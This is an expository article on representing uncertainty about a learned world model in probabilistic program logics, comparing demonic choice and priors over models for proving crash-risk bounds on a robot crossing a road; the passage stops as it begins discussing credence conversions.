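# Representing uncertainty about a world model in program logics: demonic choice, priors and sets of distributions

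## Proving a risk bound inside a learned world model

A program logic is a set of rules for proving, from a program's text, what the program will do when it runs. Theorems in classical program logics are yes-or-no claims that a program started in any state of one kind will stop in a state of another kind. Probabilistic program logics extend the method to programs that make random choices. Their theorems are about quantities, such as the probability that a run ends in a certain state or the average value of a variable at the end. When the program describes a machine and its surroundings, and that state is an accident, such a theorem can serve as a risk bound, a proved upper limit on the probability of a defined harm.

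*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) names the parts of such a proof. A world model is a mathematical description of what follows from a system's actions. A safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Because the verifier has no access to the world except through the model, an error in the model can make the result wrong even if the proof is flawless. For example, if the model has ice forming on the road once a year when it actually forms every week, the proof will give the wrong risk figure. Engineers can write a model by hand where they know or control the surroundings, as they have done for aircraft controllers. For something as complicated as an economy or an ecosystem, they may have to use machine learning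 to build the model from data, and many learning methods are prone to confident errors in novel situations.

Proving a risk bound inside a learned model leaves some doubt about whether the model is accurate. This doubt can be represented mathematically in more than one way, and the meaning of the final bound depends on which way is used.

### Programs as maps from states to distributions

A state assigns a value to each of a program's variables. An ordinary program, if it stops, takes a starting state to one final state, whereas a probabilistic program takes it to a probability distribution over final states. Dahlqvist, Silva and Kozen (2020), in *Semantics of Probabilistic Programming*, illustrate this with a command that sets a variable x to the result of a fair coin toss. On any one run, x is set to 0 or 1. Mathematically, the command maps the starting state to a distribution with weight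 1/2 on each of two states, one where x is 0 and one where x is 1, with every other variable unchanged.

The command can also run in a loop that starts with x = 0 and repeats while x = 0. The number of tosses then varies between runs and averages two, but the final distribution assigns probability 1 to x = 1. When one program runs after another, the second acts on each state the first may have produced, and the probabilities along each path multiply.

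A world model in this form has a variable for each feature of the world that matters to the specification, and a random choice wherever the modeller assumes that events depend on chance. The system's own actions are ordinary commands in the same program.

### Weakest preexpectations

The usual way to prove a risk bound is to work from the end of the program back to its beginning, keeping track of a single quantity. One could also compute the whole final distribution and add up the weights of the bad states.

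McIver and Morgan's *Abstraction, Refinement and Proof for Probabilistic Systems* calls that quantity an "expectation", meaning a function that gives each state a non-negative number. Elsewhere in probability theory, such a function is called a random variable, and "expectation" means its average. Square brackets turn a condition into an expectation. For example, [crashed] is 1 in states where a crash has happened and 0 in all others. The average of a 0/1 function over a distribution equals the probability of the condition, so a logic for reasoning about averages can also be used to reason about probabilities.

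For a program C and an expectation f on its final states, the weakest preexpectation wp(C, f) is the function that maps each starting state to the expected value of f after C has run. McIver and Morgan illustrate this with a board game. Some squares hold money, the program moves the player around the board, and the player keeps any money on the final square. Here f is the amount on each square, and wp(C, f) is the average winnings from each starting square. The name comes from Edsger Dijkstra's weakest precondition, the set of starting states from which an ordinary program is certain to reach its goal.

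Programs without loops need only a handful of rules.

| Program | What it does | wp(program, f) |
|---|---|---|
| skip | nothing | f |
| x := E | gives x the value of E | f with E in place of x |
| C₁ ; C₂ | runs C₁, then C₂ | wp(C₁, wp(C₂, f)) |
| if b then C₁ else C₂ | runs C₁ where b holds, otherwise C₂ | [b] · wp(C₁, f) + [not b] · wp(C₂, f) |
| C₁ [p] C₂ | runs C₁ with probability p, otherwise C₂ | p · wp(C₁, f) + (1 − p) · wp(C₂, f) |

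Proofs run backwards because the rule for sequence uses the preexpectation of the later program as the postexpectation of the earlier one. The rule for probabilistic choice takes a weighted average of the branches' preexpectations, and the rule for conditionals is the special case in which the weight is 1 or 0 depending on the state.

As an example, McIver and Morgan take a program that sets x to −y with probability 1/3 and to y with probability 2/3, and ask how likely x is to end up at zero or above. The rules for choice and assignment give the answer in two lines:

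```
wp( x := −y [1/3] x := y , [x ≥ 0] )
  =  1/3 · [−y ≥ 0]  +  2/3 · [y ≥ 0]
```

The result is a function of the starting state. It equals 1/3 if y is negative, 2/3 if y is positive, and 1 if y is zero, where both terms contribute.

In the early 1980s, Dexter Kozen gave a semantics and a logic of this quantitative kind for programs whose only uncertainty is probabilistic choice. McIver and Morgan later added demonic choice, which Dijkstra's language had and Kozen's lacked. A demonic choice has no probabilities attached, and a proof has to assume the outcome that is worst for the property being proved. Kaminski (2019), in *Advanced Weakest Precondition Calculi for Probabilistic Programs*, points out that the two systems basically coincide on programs without demonic choice. Hurd, McIver and Morgan (2005), in *Probabilistic guarded commands mechanized in HOL*, built the logic into a theorem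 prover, which checks every step of a proof, so a verifier need not rely on hand calculations.

Loops need a further rule, which defines a loop's preexpectation as the least solution of an equation. This complicates risk bounds in two ways. First, Kaminski shows that upper bounds are harder to establish than lower bounds, because a procedure can list all the lower bounds on an expected value but no procedure can list all the upper bounds. Second, the standard rules assign the value 0 to runs that never end. This is prudent when f marks a goal, because an endless run then counts as a failure. When f marks a harm, however, an endless run counts as harmless, so a separate proof that the program stops is needed. Neither problem arises when the task has a fixed number of steps.

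### A robot that makes ten crossings

Suppose that a robot has to cross a road ten times. A crash ends the trip. The state consists of one variable, "crashed", which is false at the start, and a single crossing is the program

```
cross  =  if crashed then skip else ( crashed := true [p] skip )
```

where p is the probability that a crossing ends in a crash. The whole task is ten copies of this program in sequence. Two world models are on offer, and they differ only in p. Under model M1, p is 0.001. Under model M2, p is 0.02. The specification permits a risk of 5 percent, so the probability that "crashed" is true at the end must not exceed 0.05.

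The postexpectation is [crashed]. Take the last crossing. If the robot has already crashed, the program does nothing and the value stays at 1. If it has not, the rule for probabilistic choice gives p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0, which is p. Hence

```
wp( cross , [crashed] )  =  [crashed] + [not crashed] · p
```

Each earlier crossing repeats the pattern. Write r(k) for the risk to an undamaged robot with k crossings still to go, so that r(0) = 0. Then

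```
r(k+1)      =  p + (1 − p) · r(k)
1 − r(k+1)  =  (1 − p) · (1 − r(k))
```

where the lower line follows from the upper one by subtraction from 1. Ten applications give r(10) = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. Under M1 this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1.0 percent. Under M2 it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18.3 percent.

The intermediate values show why the logic needs functions with values between 0 and 1. With three crossings to go, an undamaged robot has a risk of 0.0588 under M2, which already exceeds the permitted 5 percent. This number is the state's value for the rest of the computation, not the probability that something has already happened in that state.

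A proof can also use an upper bound instead of the exact risk. The wp rules are monotone, meaning that a larger postexpectation never yields a smaller preexpectation, so replacing an intermediate expression with a simpler, larger one still gives a valid upper bound. Here k · p can replace r(k). The bounds after ten crossings are then 1 percent under M1 and 20 percent under M2, slightly looser than the exact values but much quicker to obtain. Because this program always stops and contains no demonic choice, the probabilities of a crash and a safe finish add up to exactly 1, so subtracting an upper bound on the crash probability from 1 gives a lower bound on the probability of a safe finish.

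### Chance in the model and doubt about the model

Both calculations are sound, and a theorem prover would accept either. They differ only in the value of p, which came from outside the logic. The largest p that meets the specification is about 0.0051. M1's value is a fifth of that limit and M2's is four times it, so a better proof technique would not make the two verdicts agree.

The data may not resolve the difference between M1 and M2 either. Suppose the developers run ten trial crossings and see no crash. The probability of this result is 99.0 percent under M1 and 81.7 percent under M2, so a learning process with no more evidence than this could reasonably keep both models.

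There are now two kinds of uncertainty. Whether a given crossing ends in a crash is a matter of chance, or aleatoric uncertainty, and each model has a probability for it. Which model is right is a matter of doubt, or epistemic uncertainty, and no line of the robot program refers to it. *Probabilistic relations for modelling epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty* (2023) presents a program semantics with support from a theorem prover. Suppose a thousand robots of the same make attempt ten crossings each on the same road. About 10 of them will crash if M1 is right, and about 183 if M2 is right. Chance largely averages out over a fleet of that size, but the doubt remains because the same model is right for all thousand robots.

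Kaminski describes two bets that differ in how much one can say about the uncertainty. In the first, a gambler stakes an ounce of gold that a fair coin will land on heads ten times in a row. Betting against the gambler is sensible, since the gambler loses with a probability of about 99.9 percent. In the second, someone tosses a coin, a blindfolded oracle announces the result, and the gambler bets that the oracle will be right ten times in a row. The oracle may be guessing, or an accomplice may be passing it the answers. The set-up gives no basis for a probability, so one can say only that losing the bet is possible. Uncertainty to which no single probability is assigned is called Knightian uncertainty.

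The doubt between M1 and M2 could resemble either bet. Developers may have good grounds for putting odds on the two models if they have long records from similar roads, but they may have none if they are sending the robot somewhere quite new. In intermediate cases, the evidence supports only a less exact statement, such as "M1 is at least as likely as M2".

The risk is 1.0 percent if M1 is right and 18.3 percent if M2 is right. A regulator with a limit of 5 percent cannot decide from these figures whether the robot may set out, because one is below the limit and the other is above it. The certificate needs a single number, but it is not yet clear what that number should be when nobody knows which model is right.

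The answer depends on how the program represents uncertainty about the model. The program can start with a demonic choice between M1 and M2, in which case the bound must hold for both models. It can instead use a prior, a probability distribution over the two models that expresses degrees of belief before any data arrive and is then updated to a posterior. Or it can use a credal set, a closed convex set of such distributions, in which case the bound must hold for every distribution in the set.

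## Model uncertainty as demonic nondeterministic choice

A demonic choice between M1 and M2 at the start of the robot program is the simplest of the three representations. Computer scientists had a command for such choices long before anyone used it to represent uncertainty about the world, and its original purpose affects how well it suits this later use.

### Dijkstra's unpredictable choice

Edsger Dijkstra put an unpredictable choice into his guarded-command language in the mid-1970s. McIver and Morgan trace it to his habit of developing a program together with its proof of correctness. If a specification admits two different programs, it also admits a third that switches unpredictably between them, and the language needed a way to write that third program down. With ⊓ as the sign for the choice, the specification "set r to a square root of s" becomes

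```
r := −√s   ⊓   r := √s
```

An implementer may use the negative root, the positive root, or sometimes one and sometimes the other, so users of the result must be able to accept either root. The construct allowed a specification and its implementation to be written in the same language, and a designer could move from one to the other in small steps, settling a few open choices at a time. Some people at first found it needlessly confusing, because programs are already unpredictable enough. *Probably Hoare?* (Morgan, McIver and Sanders, 1999) describes the command as expressing a specifier's indifference between the options and as hiding an implementation detail from the program's user.

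Without demonic choice, Kozen's logic had no means of leaving a detail open. The language in which Morgan, McIver and their colleagues joined it to random choice is pGCL, the probabilistic guarded-command language. It can describe a coin that is only nearly fair:

```
( c := heads [0.49] c := tails )   ⊓   ( c := heads [0.51] c := tails )
```

A mint could meet this specification, but no physical coin could meet one that required a probability of exactly 0.5. McIver and Morgan already recommend such programs in their preface as a model of "our unavoidable ignorance of exact probabilities in real applications".

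### The rule for the minimum

The weakest preexpectation of a demonic choice is the smaller of the two branches' preexpectations:

```
wp( C₁ ⊓ C₂ , f )  =  min( wp(C₁, f) , wp(C₂, f) )
```

The usual picture is a demon who picks the branch that minimizes f. *pGCL for Isabelle* (Cock, 2025) gives the example of an opponent who chooses between two coins, one with a 2/3 chance of heads and one with a 2/3 chance of tails, and flips the chosen coin. The chance of heads is at least 1/3, and no higher lower bound holds.

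The minimum applies in each state separately, so the worse branch can differ from state to state. McIver and Morgan show this with two versions of their program that sets x to −y or to y. One version chooses −y with probability 1/3 and the other with 3/4. For the condition x ≥ 0, the guaranteed probability is 1/3 if y starts out negative, because the demon takes the first version, and 1/4 if y starts out positive, because the demon takes the second. Similarly, one world model may give the lower probability of safety on a wet road and another on a dry road, and the calculation uses the lower value in each state.

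### From minimum safety to maximum harm

Taking the minimum is cautious when f marks something good. When f marks a harm, an upper bound on the risk requires the maximum, because the minimum is the least harm that any resolution allows. For the robot, the minimum would be 1.0 percent, the risk under the safer model.

Kaminski defines a second function for this purpose, awp, which has the same rules as wp except that a nondeterministic choice takes the larger of the two values. The "a" stands for "angelic", since the choice now favours larger values of f. He remarks that the name fits badly when f measures something unwelcome, such as running time, because the maximum is then the worst case. The same is true when f measures crashes. He also proves that wp(C, f) is the smallest expected value of f over all ways of resolving the nondeterminism in C, and that awp(C, f) is the largest.

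Maximum harm and minimum safety are two forms of the same quantity. Fix one resolution, so that only chance remains. A run then stops after a crash with some probability h, stops without a crash with probability g, or never stops, with probability n. These add up to 1, so

```
h  =  1 − (g + n)
```

and h is largest for the resolution that makes g + n smallest. That smallest value has a name of its own. The weakest liberal preexpectation, wlp(C, f), is defined for an f that never exceeds 1, and is the minimum over resolutions of the expected value of f plus the probability that the program never stops. "Liberal" means that an endless run counts as acceptable. Hence

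```
awp( C , [crashed] )  =  1 − wlp( C , [not crashed] )
```

Kaminski states this identity for programs without demonic choice, but his proof takes the maximum and minimum over resolutions, as the argument above does, and it also holds for programs with many resolutions.

Whether an endless run is acceptable depends on the harm. A robot that waits on the pavement forever has not crashed. If waiting forever is also harmful, for example because the robot blocks an ambulance route, the right quantity is 1 − wp(C, [not crashed]), which counts every endless run as a harm. The two quantities agree for any program that stops with probability 1.

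With demonic choice in the program, the guaranteed probability of an event and the guaranteed probability of its opposite no longer add up to 1. For the robot, the guaranteed probability is 1.0 percent for a crash and 81.7 percent for a safe finish. The missing 17.3 percent is the difference between the highest and lowest crash probabilities that the choice of model allows.

### Ten crossings with two candidate models

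To put both models into one program, let p be a variable that can hold only 0.001 or 0.02, and let k be the number of crossings left. The robot starts undamaged.

```
trip  =  ( p := 0.001  ⊓  p := 0.02 ) ;
         k := 10 ;
         while k > 0 do ( cross ; k := k − 1 )
```

One could unroll the ten crossings by hand, as before. A loop invariant does the same work for any number of them. Kaminski gives the rule for upper bounds. Suppose I is an expectation that satisfies

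```
[k = 0] · [crashed]  +  [k > 0] · awp( cross ; k := k − 1 , I )   ≤   I
```

in every state. Then I is an upper bound on the loop's largest crash probability. The rule works because the loop's preexpectation is the least solution of an equation, and any I that passes this test lies at or above the least solution. Kaminski shows that the mirror-image rule for lower bounds on wp, with the inequality reversed, is unsound. So although no procedure can list all the upper bounds, a proposed upper bound is easy to check.

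For the robot, the invariant is

```
I  =  [crashed]  +  [not crashed] · (1 − 0.98ᵏ)
```

If k = 0, the second term vanishes and I equals [crashed], as the rule requires. If the robot has already crashed, both sides of the test are 1. That leaves an undamaged robot with k crossings to go. After one crossing it has either crashed, with probability p, or has k − 1 crossings left:

```
p + (1 − p) · (1 − 0.98ᵏ⁻¹)
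   =  1 − (1 − p) · 0.98ᵏ⁻¹
   ≤  1 − 0.98 · 0.98ᵏ⁻¹
   =  1 − 0.98ᵏ
```

The inequality holds because p is at most 0.02 in both models. The assignment k := 10 then turns the invariant into 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3 percent. Because p does not occur in this expression, the bound is the same for both branches of the demonic choice and for their maximum.

A more detailed invariant, with (1 − p)ᵏ in place of 0.98ᵏ, gives 1.0 percent for one branch and 18.3 percent for the other, so the maximum is still 18.3 percent. No tighter bound exists, because choosing M2 gives exactly this risk.

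We can also state the proof in terms of safety, where 0.98ᵏ is a lower bound on the liberal preexpectation of [not crashed]. This form is useful because some available tools prove only lower bounds.

### Machine-checked proofs

The HOL theory of Hurd and colleagues includes a demonic choice command and a tool that automates much of the proof. The user annotates each loop with an invariant, and the tool works backwards through the program and returns the inequalities it cannot prove. The resulting theorems are lower bounds on wlp, so for the robot the user would supply the invariant [not crashed] · 0.98ᵏ and use the identity above to turn the result into a risk bound.

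Their largest example is a voting scheme by Michael Rabin in which competing processors toss coins to elect a leader. They used the tool to prove that, if the scheme stops, the chance of a unique leader is at least 2/3 for any number of processors. The hardest part was finding the two invariants, and proving the remaining inequalities took 58 lines of proof script.

Cock's version for Isabelle, another theorem prover, adds a library of refinement laws and a comparison of two ways to prove the same theorem about a game. The first is to expand the whole program at once, which works, but the expressions generally grow exponentially with the length of the program. The second is to annotate each step and combine the results, which takes more thought, but the effort grows only linearly. A world model of realistic size would need the second method.

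More recent work has changed both the logic and the tools. *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (Zilberstein et al., 2025) uses assertions that describe the distribution of a program's outcomes, whereas wp gives one number for each starting state. Its loop rules let a user prove termination and the final distribution together. The Caesar verifier (Schröer et al., *A Deductive Verification Infrastructure for Probabilistic Programs*, 2023) passes the inequalities to an automatic solver. It has separate kinds of procedure for lower and upper bounds, so a user can state a risk bound directly.

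### What the bound means

By the theorem about the robot, the probability of a crash in ten crossings is at most 18.3 percent for every resolution of the program. The actual risk is therefore no higher than that if M1 or M2 is right. The figure is an upper bound, not anyone's estimate of the risk. A developer who is almost sure of M1 and one who is almost sure of M2 get the same number from the same proof, because the calculation doesn't use degrees of belief in the models.

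McIver and Morgan show that a random choice between two programs satisfies whatever the demonic choice between them satisfies. This holds because a weighted average of two risks cannot exceed the larger one. Two developers who assign quite different odds to M1 and M2 can therefore both accept the 18.3 percent bound.

They may not find it equally useful. The regulator's limit was 5 percent, so the robot gets no certificate. The failed proof shows that the risk is above 5 percent under one model on the list, not that the actual risk is above 5 percent. The developer who is almost sure of M1 may think the refusal absurd.

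### Refinement

Bounds of this kind survive when the list of models shrinks. McIver and Morgan define refinement through wp: a program C′ refines C if

```
wp( C , f )  ≤  wp( C′ , f )      for every expectation f, in every state
```

Removing one branch of a demonic choice always gives a refinement, because the value of either branch is at least the minimum of the two. If records from similar roads rule out M2, the developers can delete it from the program, and the old bound of 18.3 percent still holds without a new proof. Redoing the proof gives them a tighter bound of 1.0 percent.

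Refinement also covers values between the listed ones. A single crossing with a crash probability of 0.01 refines the demonic choice between a crossing under M1 and a crossing under M2, because a random choice with weights of 10/19 on M1 and 9/19 on M2 gives exactly that probability. Listing the two ends of an interval is therefore enough to cover a single crossing with any crash probability in between. McIver and Morgan use the same technique for manufacturing tolerances.

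The words "every expectation" in the definition are necessary. It might seem enough to compare the guaranteed probability of each event, but Morgan and colleagues give two programs that defeat this test:

```
fair    =  x := A  ⊓  ( x := B [1/2] x := C )
unfair  =  ( x := A ⊓ x := B )  [1/2]  ( x := A ⊓ x := C )
```

The two programs guarantee the same probability for every set of outcomes. For example, both guarantee that x differs from B with probability at least 1/2, and neither guarantees any positive probability of B. But if A is worth 1, B is worth 2 and C is worth 0, "fair" guarantees an average of 1, while "unfair" guarantees only 1/2, because its demonic choice comes after the coin toss and can select A in one case and C in the other.

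Values like these arise whenever another program follows. If x records where the robot stops, the next stage of its journey has a different chance of success from each place. A list of worst-case probabilities for one component is therefore not enough to prove a bound for the system that contains it, but the full function wp is. For Morgan and colleagues, this is why the logic must use expectations once demonic choice is present.

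Refinement is sure to preserve a bound on harm only if the original program stops with probability 1, or if the bound counts endless runs as harmful. In pGCL an endless loop has a wp of 0 for every f, so every program refines it, including one that crashes at once. The loop never reaches a crashed final state, so its crash bound is 0, but the crashing program's bound is 1. The robot's trip always stops, so refinement preserves its bound.

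### From an implementer's freedom to a developer's ignorance

Dijkstra left the choice to an implementer, but in the robot program no one can choose whether M1 or M2 is right. Within a few lines, McIver and Morgan switch from treating the choice as free to treating it as an unknown fact. They first write that "we do not know or care" which branch the program takes, and then apply the same calculation to a device from a factory. Inspection of the production method has established a tolerance, and a buyer who takes one device from the warehouse can conclude nothing about it beyond the calculated bound.

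Treating model uncertainty as demonic choice doesn't affect the arithmetic. The maximum over a list of models is a valid bound if the right model is on the list, regardless of why we don't know which one it is. Refinement also carries over. An experiment that excludes a model shrinks the set of possibilities in the same way as an implementer committing to an option, and bounds proved for the larger set remain valid for the smaller one.

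The freedom to refine a demonic choice by deleting branches does not carry over to model uncertainty. A specifier who is indifferent between two square roots will accept either, so an implementer can drop one without giving a reason. Developers are not indifferent between M1 and M2. If they drop M2 because the proof fails with it, they are claiming that M2 does not describe the road, and they need evidence for that. Deleting a branch is a correct refinement step in both cases, so the logic does not enforce this requirement. A chain of machine-checked refinements could therefore begin with all the models the developers consider possible and end with only the most convenient one.

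The guarantee that the list is complete also doesn't carry over to a learned world model. A specification is complete because its author says so, and an implementer who delivers something else has broken the agreement. The buyer of the factory device has a weaker guarantee, but can still rely on the inspection. A learned model's list contains only what the learning process and its designers produced. If the true crash probability is 0.03, which is not on the list, the theorem about the robot is still correct, but the risk on the road is higher than 18.3 percent.

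The worst-case assumption also needs a different justification when the uncertainty is about a world model. An implementer may well choose the option that is cheapest or most awkward for the user, so planning for the worst has some basis in how people behave. A road makes no such choice, so assuming the worse model is a policy of caution and must be defended as one. Kaminski insists that it is not meaningful to attach a probability to either branch of a nondeterministic choice, and that assigning 1/2 to each only looks self-evident. His warning suits Knightian uncertainty, such as the blindfolded oracle. But if the developers have years of records that favour M1, the demonic choice discards that information.

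Another difference is that McIver and Morgan allow the choice to vary from run to run, which is natural for an implementer, whereas a fact about the road stays the same. The robot program keeps this fact fixed by making its choice once, before the first crossing.

### The cost of one more model

Since nothing guarantees that the list is complete, careful developers will want to lengthen it. Each addition can only raise the bound.

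| Crash probabilities per crossing on the list | Bound for ten crossings |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.0% |
| 0.001, 0.02 | 18.3% |
| 0.001, 0.02, 0.05 | 40.1% |
| 0.001, 0.02, 0.05, 1 | 100% |

The last row adds a model in which every crossing ends in a crash. The bound is now 1, which holds for any probability and so gives the regulator no information. Even if the developers thought the new model had only one chance in a billion of being right, so that it added at most a billionth to their average risk, it alone would set the demonic bound at 1.

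A single safe crossing refutes this model, but others are harder to rule out. A model in which the first ten crossings are safe and every later one ends in a crash fits the record of ten trial crossings perfectly, better than M1 does, and a similar model can be written to fit any finite record. If the list contains every model that is logically consistent with the data, the demonic bound will be 1 for almost any system that can fail.

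A defender of the method can answer that the bound is correct, because the list does contain a model in which the robot fails, and that the remedy is a better list. This is a fair reply when the list comes from something like a factory inspection. For a learned world model, though, someone has to decide which models are too far-fetched to include, and that is a judgement about how likely they are. Demonic choice was supposed to keep such judgements out of the proof, but the result still depends on them, and the theorem prover checks only the reasoning that comes after the list is chosen.

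How much assuming the worst case weakens the guarantee also depends on the system. Hurd et al. and Cock both verify the Monty Hall game, in which a host hides a prize behind one of three doors, the contestant guesses, and the host opens another door that does not hide the prize. Both programs let a demon hide the prize, so the contestant knows nothing about its location. A contestant who guesses at random and then switches still wins with probability 2/3. The demon cannot reduce this probability, because a random first guess is wrong two times in three wherever the prize is. The robot has no such protection, because its risk depends entirely on p.

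pGCL also offers a compromise, which is to limit how often the demon has a say. Hurd and colleagues describe a program that gives the right result with probability at least 0.95 by writing a random choice with a demonic choice inside it, so that the demon can affect only 5 percent of runs. The same construction works for models. Suppose the developers will say that M1 or M2 is right with a probability of at least 0.99, and that in the remaining cases the robot may be certain to crash:

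```
( p := 0.001  ⊓  p := 0.02 )   [0.99]   p := 1
```

When p can be 1, the largest crash probability is 0.99 · 0.183 + 0.01 · 1, or 19.1 percent, so the far-fetched model now adds less than one percentage point to the bound. But the 0.99 is a probability that a model is right, and demonic choice was meant to avoid the need for such probabilities. The developers have to justify it with evidence from outside the proof.

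## Model uncertainty as a prior over programs

The compromise at the end of the discussion of demonic choice already assumed a 0.99 probability that M1 or M2 is right. Developers who can defend such a number may also be able to assign a probability to each model on the list. These credences, or degrees of belief, form a prior.

### The averaging rule

Putting a prior into the robot program takes one change. A random choice replaces the demonic one at the start:

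```
trip  =  ( p := 0.001  [0.95]  p := 0.02 ) ;
         k := 10 ;
         while k > 0 do ( cross ; k := k − 1 )
```

The program draws a world model once and then runs it. The logic needs no new rule for this, because the language already includes random choice. The same rules apply whether a probability measures someone's belief, like the 0.95 here, or how often robots crash, like the 0.02.

The proof does need the more detailed of the two loop invariants from the demonic treatment, the one with (1 − p)ᵏ. The simpler one does not mention p, so it would give 18.3 percent for every prior. For an undamaged robot with ten crossings to go, the detailed invariant equals 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. The rule for random choice then takes the weighted average of the two branches:

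```
0.95 · (1 − 0.999¹⁰)  +  0.05 · (1 − 0.98¹⁰)
   =  0.0095 + 0.0091
   =  0.0186
```

The result is about 1.9 percent, below the regulator's limit of 5 percent. Almost half of it comes from M2, although M2 has a credence of only 0.05. If the developers had given each model a credence of 0.5, the same proof would have given 9.6 percent, almost twice the limit.

For a longer list of models, let risk(m) be the crash probability that wp gives for model m. Then

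```
wp( draw m ; run m , [crashed] )  =  sum over all m of  prior(m) · risk(m)
```

The list can be infinite. Kaminski includes a command that assigns a variable a random value from any distribution, and its wp rule replaces the sum with an integral. For example, if p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.02, the average risk is 9.4 percent.

Far-fetched models affect the result much less here than under demonic choice. If the model in which every crossing ends in a crash has a credence of 0.001, it adds only about a tenth of a percentage point to the average crash probability.

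Kaminski proves that wp is linear for programs without demonic choice, so the average harm from crashes plus the average harm from delays equals the average total harm. With demonic choice, adding the separate worst cases can overstate the worst-case total, because the worst model for crashes may not be the worst model for delays.

### Priors from program length and from grammars

With two candidate models, the developers can state their credence in each. But a learned world model may be any program in some language, and nobody can assign weights to infinitely many programs one at a time, so the prior has to come from a rule.

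In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed a rule that gives shorter programs more weight. A program of n bits gets the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so each additional bit halves the weight. The weights add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another. A model with a special clause for one bad night in March gets less weight than the same model without it, but every model that a computer can run gets some weight. The sum over all programs is not computable, because no procedure can determine which programs will ever produce an output, so practical systems use smaller languages.

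*Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling* (Saad, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2019) defines a prior with a grammar, a set of rules that generates every program in a language. Its language for time series has five basic patterns, including a linear trend and a periodic cycle. The grammar picks a single basic pattern with probability 0.7. With probability 0.3, it joins two smaller programs by adding them, multiplying them or switching from one to the other at some date. The prior probability of a program is the product of the probabilities of all the choices that produce it. Leaving numerical parameters aside, a linear trend alone has probability 0.7 · 0.2 = 0.14. A linear trend plus a cycle has probability 0.3 · 0.45 · 0.14 · 0.14, where 0.45 is the probability of choosing addition. This is about 0.0026, roughly a fiftieth of the probability of the trend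 alone. Longer programs get less weight, as they do under Solomonoff's rule, but every program in the language has a nonzero probability.

They tried the method on the number of airline passengers worldwide between 1948 and 1960. Their algorithm repeatedly rewrites a random part of a program, then keeps or rejects the change depending on how well the new version fits the data. They drew 60 programs from the resulting posterior. A linear trend appeared in 95 percent of them, a cycle in 95 percent, and a change point in only 22 percent. A verifier could estimate the risk of a crash in the same way, by computing each sampled program's crash probability with wp and averaging the 60 results.

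### Language models that write world models

A grammar of this kind contains no knowledge of roads or kidneys. Large language models can supply some of this knowledge, and in the past two years several research groups have had them write world models as programs. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a 2026 survey, notes that this helps verification because the language model only writes the code. Running it is a separate, reproducible step, which allows formal proofs about the code.

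In *Large Language Bayes*, Domke (2025) explicitly defines a formal model's prior probability as the probability that a language model would write it in response to a user's plain-language description of a problem. The language model writes many such models, software fits each one to the data, and the answer is a weighted average over all of them. If the question is whether the robot will crash, this is the averaging rule again, with posterior weights.

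*A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026) presents ModelSMC, a system for work with scientific simulators that maintains a population of candidate programs. In each round it copies programs that fit the data well, drops poor ones, and has a language model rewrite some of the rest using comments on earlier attempts. Each program's weight is an estimate of how probable the data would be if that program were right.

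One test of ModelSMC used a published model of how the kidney regulates potassium, with its hormone mechanism replaced by a constant. The data were measurements taken at five times on each of four diets. ModelSMC gave most of its weight to a narrow family of mechanisms that closely resembled the missing one. In another test, ModelSMC generated 1,445 programs over ten runs as additions to a standard model of a nerve cell. Programs with a particular slow potassium current ranked first in nine of the ten runs.

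Keeping a population of programs did not improve the fit. Wahl and colleagues describe the results as comparable, but a simpler version with a single program had a better median score on all three of their main tasks. The population still matters for a risk bound because it records which rival models remain plausible.

Other systems discard this information. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (Six, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a language model used ten recorded trajectories per task to write world models for small grid worlds and puzzle games in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings. The resulting agents were competitive with conventional learning systems that used 330 times as many episodes. During the search, the software looks for situations in which the candidate models disagree and passes them to the language model as hints. At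 the end, though, it picks one program at random from those with scores close to the best, and the agent plans with that program alone. A risk bound proved in that program would be like a bound proved in M1 with no mention of M2. By contrast, the agent in *Language and Experience* (2025) keeps a distribution over programs for the rules of a game and updates it on its own experience and advice in words.

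Many of these programs also leave out chance. *CASSANDRA* (2026) describes the well-known system WorldCoder as assuming a deterministic environment, and finds that the probabilistic alternatives had not yet been tested in complex settings. So language models can already produce candidate models for a prior, but mostly for worlds much simpler than a busy road.

### A low average and a high risk

The bound of 1.9 percent is an average weighted by the developers' credences, not the risk under either model. For the fleet of a thousand robots, the expected number of crashes is about 19, but anyone who holds this prior should expect the actual number to be close to 10 or close to 183.

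Someone who wants to minimise the expected number of crashes can reasonably argue that the average is the right quantity. Over many unrelated projects, the overall crash rate would be close to the average of the bounds if the credences match how often the models turn out to be right. This defence is weaker for a single large deployment, where one mistake about the world affects every copy of the system at once.

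*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Averaging their predictions is like holding a vote, and the member who correctly predicts harm may be outvoted. If 19 members believe in M1 and one believes in M2, the average is the robot's 1.9 percent, so the robot gets its certificate even if M2 is correct. Bengio and colleagues therefore base their bound on cautious theories that remain plausible.

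Unlike a demonic bound, an averaged bound can also fail when the list of models shrinks. If new evidence rules out M1, the average rises from 1.9 to 18.3 percent, and the old certificate no longer reflects the developers' beliefs. A certificate that uses a prior therefore needs to include the prior and the data it is based on.

### Converting an average into a credence

A regulator may prefer a statement about the risk itself, such as "we are 95 percent confident that the risk is at most 5 percent". Markov's inequality turns a bound on the average risk into a statement of this form. Suppose the average risk is at most ε · δ. If the models with a risk above ε had a total credence of more than δ, they alone would contribute more than ε · δ to the average. Their total credence is therefore at most δ, so the credence that the risk is at most ε is at least 1 − δ.

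Kaminski proves the inequality within the wp calculus, so it can be part of a machine-checked proof. Let "draw" be the opening random choice alone, and let "risk" be the crash probability of the rest of the program, as a function of the model drawn. In every state,

```
ε · [risk ≥ ε]   ≤   risk
```

because the left side is ε where the risk is at least ε and 0 elsewhere. Applying wp to both sides preserves the inequality, and the constant ε can move outside:

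```
wp( draw , [risk ≥ ε] )   ≤   wp( draw , risk ) / ε
```

The left side is the credence that the risk is at least ε, and the right side is the averaged bound divided by ε. The following results are for the robot, with ε set to the regulator's 5 percent.

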